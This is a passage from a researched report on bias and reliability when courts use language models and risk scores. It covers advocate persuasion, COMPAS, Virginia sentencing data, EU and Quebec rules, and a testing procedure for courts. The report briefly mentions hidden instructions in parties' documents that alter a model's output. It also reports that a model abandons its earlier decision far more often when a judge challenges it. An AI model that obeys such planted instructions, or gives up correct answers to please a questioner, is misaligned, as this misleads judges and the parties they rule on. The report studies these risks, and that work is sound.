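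Some of this influence is legitimate, because a better advocate may raise a legal point that the other missed. An advocate given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat an otherwise identical advocate without the summary in all eight match-ups, though mostly by small margins. But the judges also responded to something other than the legal points, since they found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their rankings are a weak standard.

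A low persuadability score is not always good. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest scores because it could barely tell the arguments apart. Reversing the order of the two sides changed its decision in 58% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from random choice and 11% to 38% for the other set-ups.

Suttle and Lillis attribute most of these changed decisions to the order of the arguments, which is convincing for some models but not for all. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs of the same prompt would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases. Its decision changed in 11% of cases when the order was reversed, which could be random inconsistency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time without arguments, but its decision changed in 18% of cases when the order was reversed, so the order probably mattered.

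A model that is swayed by skilled argument can disadvantage groups whose members more often lack lawyers, even if it ignores race and gender. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of winning a close case with a lawyer and a 30% chance without one. If 30% of group A and 60% of group B have no lawyer, group A will win 44% of its close cases (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30%) and group B will win 38%. A counterfactual audit that changes only the names would miss this six-point gap, because both versions would contain the same arguments. To find it, a court could have one program rewrite both sides' arguments to a similar standard and count how often the decision changes.

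The effect in real courts could be larger or smaller than in the experiment. Even the weakest advocate was a capable language model, and many people who represent themselves write less clearly. But the cases were unusually difficult, and argument should matter less when the law is clear. A free AI tool that drafts arguments could also narrow the gap, although Scottish Legal News' *Study* reports the researchers' concern that the advantage may pass to whoever has the better tool. Good lawyers sway human judges too, and Suttle and Lillis did not measure by how much, so their results don't show that models are more easily swayed.

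### Current models and judges who use them

Most of these experiments used models that are now outdated. Even *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), which compared models with laypeople and legal professionals over about 50,000 decisions, used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It examined the conflict between following rules and doing justice in the individual case. No experiment described here gave current models and practising judges the same case files with only the defendant's race or gender changed.

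The people and the models also worked separately, but in court a judge would normally work with a model, and the two together may behave differently from either alone. When Suttle and Lillis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an argument against its original decision, it switched sides in 11% of trials. When the conversation also included that decision, it switched in 55%. A judge who questions a model's recommendation could therefore lead it to abandon a correct answer and mistake its agreement for independent support.

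Researchers could measure how a model's recommendations affect bias by randomly assigning judges to decide with or without them, using male and female versions of each case file. Suppose judges alone give men 14 months and women 10, and the model recommends 13 and 12. If the judges move halfway towards each recommendation, the sentences become 13.5 and 11 months, and the gap falls from 4 months to 2.5. But if the recommendations vary, and judges follow the harsher ones for men and the milder ones for women, the final gap could be larger than both the judges' original gap and the model's.

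## Evidence and rules from courts that use these tools

Courts already use language models, but the published accounts include no results by race or gender. The best evidence of how judges treat software's advice comes from older risk scores, which estimate whether a person will offend again. These scores are calculated from facts such as age and criminal record, using statistical formulas rather than language models.

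### Documented uses of language models

The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a trial in which 22 volunteer judges used nine AI assistants over 98 days. The assistants revised and translated text, searched statutes such as the Civil Code and checked citations. The court did not allow them to draft judgments or interpret the law. The assistants could not open case files or browse the web, so judges had to paste in excerpts, leaving out anything confidential. The summary does not name the model behind the assistants or describe its training data.

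The judges held 893 sessions, more than half of them with the writing assistant. The court also scored the answers to 90 test questions. Writing and translation scored 9.3 to 9.8 out of 10 and legal research 7.8 to 9.0, but the citation assistant produced a hallucination (made-up content). Ninety questions are few for nine assistants. An assistant that received ten questions and answered them all correctly could still have a true error rate as high as 26%.

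No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence that it had no influence, because people often don't notice what influences them. The US judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, for example, never mentioned the defendant's characteristics in their written reasons. The court did not compare outcomes by group, though there may have been few differences to find because the tasks were so far removed from the decision. The trial's most useful lesson for testers is that a platform update can make earlier tests out of date. An update to Microsoft's platform changed how the assistants behaved, and the team had to test everything again.

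*Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* lists tools in several other countries, some of them more directly involved in decisions. Catalonia has tried a generative tool for repetitive commercial rulings, and some Chinese courts have software that recommends judgments in summary proceedings. Singapore's small-claims pilots use a model to summarise material and guide users. Registrars check samples of the output for accurate citations, neutrality and differences between groups, but the article gives no results. Brazil's Superior Labour Court has used the program Bem-te-vi since 2018 to sort appeals by theme, but it isn't a language model. According to the Stimson Center's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems*, Türkiye's courts have software that summarises legal texts and classifies documents.

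In the United States, more is known about judges' own use of AI than about any official tool. The survey of federal judges that found few using AI to inform decisions also found that more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, and about 22% used one weekly or daily (Queens Daily Eagle, *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors*, 2026). The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) pointed out that some judges may use a language model without realising it, because suppliers are adding generative AI to many ordinary programs, and a court that monitors only its official tools will miss this use.

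### Invented citations and undetected bias

The known failures in court mostly involve invented content. In 2025, two US federal judges had to withdraw and rewrite orders. An intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and the order contained invented quotations. A clerk for Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used the AI tool Perplexity to draft an order in a civil rights case. That order named the wrong parties and included allegations that were not in the complaint.

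None of the sources on these courts describes a ruling that a language model made unfair because of someone's race or gender. This is weak evidence that no such ruling exists, because bias is harder to detect than an invented citation, which a lawyer can expose in minutes by looking it up. If a model lengthened women's sentences by 5%, a woman who should have received 20 months would receive 21, and an appeal court would see nothing unusual. Only a comparison of hundreds of cases could reveal the pattern, and no court has published such a comparison.

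### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that US courts have used for bail, sentencing and parole. It rates people from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire and their criminal history. Race is not an input. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which compared the scores of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with any new charges they faced in the next two years. Among people with no new charges, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have had a high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool was well calibrated, meaning a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups.

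Both claims can be true, as an invented example shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Reoffended, among those rated high-risk | 18 of 30 (60%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated low-risk | 14 of 70 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Did not reoffend | 68 | 56 |
| False-positive rate | 12 of 68 (18%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Each rating means the same thing for both groups, but people in group B who would not have reoffended are more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as their counterparts in group A. This happens because the overall reoffending rate is 32% in group A and 44% in group B. When these rates differ, a calibrated score that makes mistakes can't also have equal false-positive and true-positive rates across the groups. A court therefore has to decide which kind of equality it needs before it tests a tool.

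The length of the follow-up also affects the results. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) reanalysed the COMPAS data and initially found no racial difference in reoffending within risk groups, but a significant difference appeared among people rated low-risk after about nine months. The paper suggests that housing, jobs and social support may contribute to this difference. All such figures also depend on policing. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a score calibrated to arrests will overstate that group's risk.

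COMPAS was not very accurate for anyone. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that its predictions of reoffending were correct 61% of the time according to ProPublica and 68% according to Northpointe. Later research found that untrained people could predict reoffending about as accurately.

*Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* states that the tool's bias significantly raised the rate at which African Americans were denied parole. ProPublica's analysis can't support this, because it compared scores with later charges, not with parole decisions. To measure how scores affect outcomes, researchers have to study how judges use them.

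### Sentencing recommendations in Virginia

Virginia has some of the best data on this question. In 1994, the state abolished parole, which meant longer prison stays for violent offenders. To free up prison space, legislators told the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk score for nonviolent offenders, according to *Assessing Risk*. Starting in July 2002, judges saw the score before sentencing, and a low-risk score came with a recommendation for an alternative to prison, such as probation.

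Yi-Jen "Ian" Ho, a management researcher at Tulane University, studied more than 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny. The results below come from the university's January 2024 press release, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, which calls the sentencing tool AI.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Low-risk offenders' chance of avoiding jail or prison | Rose by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny |
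| Jail terms for people with a recommendation | Nearly a month shorter on average |
| Reoffending when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative | About 14% |
| Reoffending when the judge chose incarceration instead | 25.71% |
| Gap between women and men | Smaller |
| Black offenders compared with similar white offenders | 6% less likely to receive probation, and jail terms a month longer |

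Ho concludes that following the advice reduces both incarceration and reoffending. The fall in incarceration for low-risk offenders is plausible, but the reoffending figures don't show that jail caused the difference. Judges may have rejected the advice when they were worried by something the score leaves out, such as a threat made in court. If those offenders were already more likely to reoffend, their reoffending rate would have been higher than that of offenders whose judges followed the advice, even with identical sentences.

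The smaller gender gap is also ambiguous. Judges had been more lenient with women, so the gap could have shrunk because men received lighter sentences or because women received harsher ones.

The racial difference arose from how judges applied the tool's advice. They generally treated Black and white defendants with the same risk score equally harshly, but when the tool recommended probation, they denied it to Black defendants more often than to white defendants. Ho suggests that judges pause and reconsider before departing from a recommendation, and that judges and policymakers receive regular feedback.

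Unconscious bias and practical obstacles are both possible explanations for the refusals. *Judging Risk*, a study of the same tool, found that only 42% of offenders rated low-risk received an alternative sentence, and that the rate varied very widely between judges and between courts. A strong majority of the judges surveyed said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. If Black defendants more often live in such areas, this lack could explain part of the racial gap. Comparing defendants within the same court would help separate the two explanations.

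Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, also studied sentencing with risk scores, but their results were less encouraging. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but the study detected no overall fall in incarceration and no gain in public safety. These findings can be consistent with Ho's results for low-risk offenders, because if judges treat a low score as a reason for probation and a high score as a reason for a longer sentence, the two effects on incarceration can cancel out.

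Judges' reliance on a tool can also change over time. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites research showing that Virginia's judges followed the risk tool at first and relied on it less later. An evaluation in the first six months could therefore overestimate a tool's lasting effect, whether good or bad. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) used interviews in Pennsylvania, which introduced a sentencing risk score in 2020, to study why such a tool meets resistance inside the courts.

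### When judges follow advice selectively

A tool that treats two groups equally can still be part of an unequal process. In this invented example, judges give alternative sentences only to people for whom the tool recommends one:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative sentences before the tool | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 10 points |
| Alternatives recommended by the tool | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 points |
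| Recommendations that judges follow | 30 of 50 (60%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 12 points |
| Alternative sentences with the tool | 30 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 6 points |

The tool's demographic parity difference is zero, so it would pass an audit of its recommendations. The final sentences still differ by six points because judges follow the advice more often for white defendants. But the gap was ten points before the court used the tool, so withdrawing the tool could make the inequality worse. A court needs all four rows to know whether the tool helps. In Virginia, sentences were racially unequal even before judges had the score, so unequal use of the advice does not prove that the tool widened the gap.

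*Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tries to solve this problem by redesigning the tool. Its method looks for recommendations that won't make final decisions less fair when judges follow only some of them, instead of assuming that judges always follow them. The researchers tested it in a simulation with 22,433 Virginia sentencing decisions by 206 judges. They had to assume that judges would follow a redesigned tool in the same pattern as the original one, which is doubtful if reliance changes over time.

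Judges can be selective in more ways with a language model's draft ruling than with a risk score, because the score is one number while the draft contains many statements that a judge can keep, soften or delete. For example, two defendants could receive the same draft and the same outcome, but the judge could strengthen the criticism of only one of them. A log of accepted and rejected recommendations would not show this difference, so a court would have to compare the drafts with the final text.

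### European rules and their dates

The EU AI Act (2024) classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a particular case. The European Commission's examples include software that drafts the reasoning of a judgment or decisions in small claims. Software that only improves the style of a judge's text is exempt, as is software that checks a finished draft for factual questions the judge overlooked. Software that anonymises judgments is outside the category altogether.

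The Commission assesses a product by what its parts do together. A program that only extracts and groups the facts of similar claims could be exempt. If it also searches earlier decisions and suggests text for the ruling, the whole product is high-risk, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by describing it as three separate modules.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, suited to the place where the system will operate and, as far as possible, free of errors. A summarising model trained on American litigation, like the one that inserted "United States" into summaries of Indian cases, would be hard to justify using in a European court. The article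 doesn't specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups, so a developer could choose the measure on which its product looks best.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by that date don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A court that buys a drafting tool in early 2027 could use it for more than three years before these duties apply.

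The same regulation makes it easier to check for bias. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems could process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. The new Article 4a gives courts and other users of these systems the same permission. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it after use.

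A comparison of real outcomes by ethnicity usually needs this permission, but a counterfactual audit seldom does because it uses invented identities. The data may not be shared with other parties, so a court would probably have to make the comparison itself instead of sending the records to the supplier. The article allows courts to check for bias but does not require them to.

The Council of Europe's guidance is stricter, but not binding. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* reports that the guidance advises against using a tool in adjudication when nobody can audit its training data or source code, or rule out bias. Applied literally, this advice would exclude most commercial language models, because their developers don't publish their training text.

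### Quebec's guidelines and North American court rules

On 31 August 2026, the chief judges of Quebec's courts signed common recommendations on generative AI. These recommendations, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, advise judges not to use it to reason about the law, assess evidence or credibility, decide the outcome or write the reasons for a decision. Judges may consider using it to translate or correct their own texts, except draft judgments, and to prepare chronologies, write purely descriptive summaries and search within a particular document. They must check all output against the source.

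The guidelines allow a tool to select information descriptively, by reproducing what someone said and in what order, but only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible. This distinction is hard to apply to summaries. If a witness spends two minutes of a three-hour testimony on an earlier threat, deciding whether to include it in a one-page summary requires judging how much the threat matters.

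An optional checklist is more practical. Judges use it to check whether they formed their own analysis before opening the tool and kept a record of it, which should reduce anchoring on the tool's output. The guidelines also warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions that change a model's output. The guidelines tell judges to learn to recognise bias and call for rigorous evaluation of any tool designed to assist them, but don't specify a test for differences between groups.

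Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving a US federal effort to write rules on AI, amid disagreement about the burden on litigators and the definition of AI. New York's state courts already require staff to take a training course and use only approved tools. A bill introduced in the state senate in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to issue an order that cites invented law. Its sponsor, Michelle Hinchey, hopes to pass it in 2027. The bill's definition of misconduct would not cover a biased draft with genuine citations.

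Two court decisions deal with bias in risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores at sentencing only if the score did not determine the sentence and the judge gave independent reasons. Reports containing the score also had to warn of its limitations, including possible bias. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had breached its legal duty by using risk tools on an Indigenous prisoner without taking reasonable steps to check that they worked for Indigenous people.

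*Loomis* relies mainly on warning judges about the score, which does little if they still apply the same score differently to Black and white defendants. *Ewert* requires evidence that the tool works for the group in question. *Ewert* is the better precedent for language models, because a judge can't tell from a general warning about bias which output to distrust or in which direction to correct it.

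### Whether to limit models to narrow tasks

*Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* argues that courts should not let language models influence the outcomes of cases. Models inherit bias from past judgments, and developers can limit it but not remove it. Judges have a duty to be impartial and to appear so to an informed observer. The article concludes that, because the risk is foreseeable, courts should use models only where a judge can check the result. For Ukraine, it recommends using them to find cases and statutes, check drafts for clarity and accurate citations, and point out provisions the judge may have missed.

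The article's argument proves less than its title suggests. Human judges also have biases that nobody can fully remove, so the existence of some bias can't settle who should do a task. The amount of bias matters, and the article does not measure it. Its case for narrow tasks is better supported, because errors in a citation are easy to find, whereas few courts could currently show that a model recommends sentences fairly.

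Tools for narrow tasks can also be biased. The tool for finding missed provisions would compare a draft with the law that courts applied in similar cases. Suppose courts applied a hardship rule to 60% of local defendants and 40% of comparable migrants, and the tool suggests any rule that courts applied in more than half of similar cases. If the tool uses a defendant's registered home to find similar cases, it will suggest the hardship rule for locals and never for migrants. The judge could verify that the rule exists but would get no reminder to consider it for a migrant.

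The article also objects to the cost of such a system, which it estimates at €10–20 million to introduce and €1–3 million a year to maintain. Courts don't publish their costs, so the estimate is based on figures for AI in healthcare and could be far off for a small tool.

One argument for these tools is that monitored use can reduce disparities that judges would otherwise create. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that racial disparities in pretrial detention fell as judges followed the recommendations more often. Judges who usually followed them released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, with no difference in reoffending. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports an estimate that following an algorithm's release advice could cut the jail population by 42% without increasing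 missed court dates.

The disparity may have shrunk partly because judges detained fewer people. If judges detain 60% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants, the gap is ten points. If they then release half of each group's detainees, the gap falls to five points, but Black defendants are still 1.17 times as likely as white defendants to be in jail. The people released benefit, but the tool has not made judges treat the two groups more alike.

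A tool can also be biased and still be less biased than judges. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) found that a Virginia risk score misclassified Black defendants more often than white ones, and that judges did so to an even greater extent. Judges might therefore have reduced the pretrial disparity by following the score more closely. For a different Virginia tool, used in sentencing, simulations suggest that full compliance with the tool might have slightly widened the racial gap.

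All of this evidence concerns risk scores, which are easier to monitor than language models. A fixed formula gives the same result for the same inputs, and researchers can compare its prediction with what the person later did. No later event can prove that a draft child custody ruling was right. The reply is a good reason to run carefully measured trials of language models, but it does not yet justify letting them recommend outcomes in ordinary cases. Until such trials exist, narrow uses are safer, provided the court tests those too.

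### A procedure for deciding on a tool

A court can use the following steps to decide whether to adopt a language model and whether to keep it. The steps can be less demanding for a search tool than for a tool that drafts the reasons for a decision.

1. Define the task and record how staff do it now, including outcomes by group. Choose the fairness measure and the largest acceptable gap before seeing any results from the supplier.
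2. Demand documents. The supplier should name the exact model and version, describe the legal text it added, including courts, years and filters, and provide every test result by group. The contract should give the court audit rights and advance notice of updates. If the supplier can't describe the training text, the court should rely on its own tests and keep the tool away from outcomes.
3. Test the tool on recent local cases that the model can't have seen during training. Run a counterfactual audit on those in which the changed trait is legally irrelevant, using cues typical of local files. For tasks without a yes/no answer, such as translation and summaries, ask reviewers who don't know the person's group to count omissions and changes of meaning.
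4. Test judges together with the tool. Randomly assign volunteers to decide old or invented cases with or without it, and compare their decisions by group.
5. Limit use in writing. Judges should record a provisional view before opening any suggestion that could affect the outcome, check every source and explain the decision in their own words. The court should tell the parties what the tool did.
6. Introduce the tool in a random selection of courtrooms first. The others then show what would have happened without it. Quebec's pilot gave some judges access later than others, and a court could use the same arrangement to compare outcomes.
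7. Repeat the tests after every update, and name someone with the power to suspend the tool.

For each case, the court should log the model version, the judge's provisional view, the model's output, the final decision, any reason for departing from the output and, later, the result of any appeal. It should store people's gender and ethnicity separately, and only those who analyse the data should have access to them. It should also log cases in which a judge could have used the tool but didn't, because judges may avoid it for one group more than another.

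The log must cover enough cases to detect a disparity. In the example of selective advice, judges followed 60% of recommendations for white defendants and 48% for Black defendants. A court needs about 270 recommendations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance threshold. It needs about 850 defendants per group to detect the resulting difference in sentences, 30% against 24%. A small court would have to combine its log with those of similar courts or wait years to collect enough cases.

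If the log shows a gap above the limit, the court should pause new uses of the tool and find out where the gap arises. If it arises in the model's output, the court should switch to a different model or narrow the task. If the output is equal but judges follow it unequally, the court should review the cases where they rejected it and look for practical causes, such as a lack of probation places. Before removing the tool permanently, the court should measure the gap in courtrooms that never had it, because the gap may be larger there.
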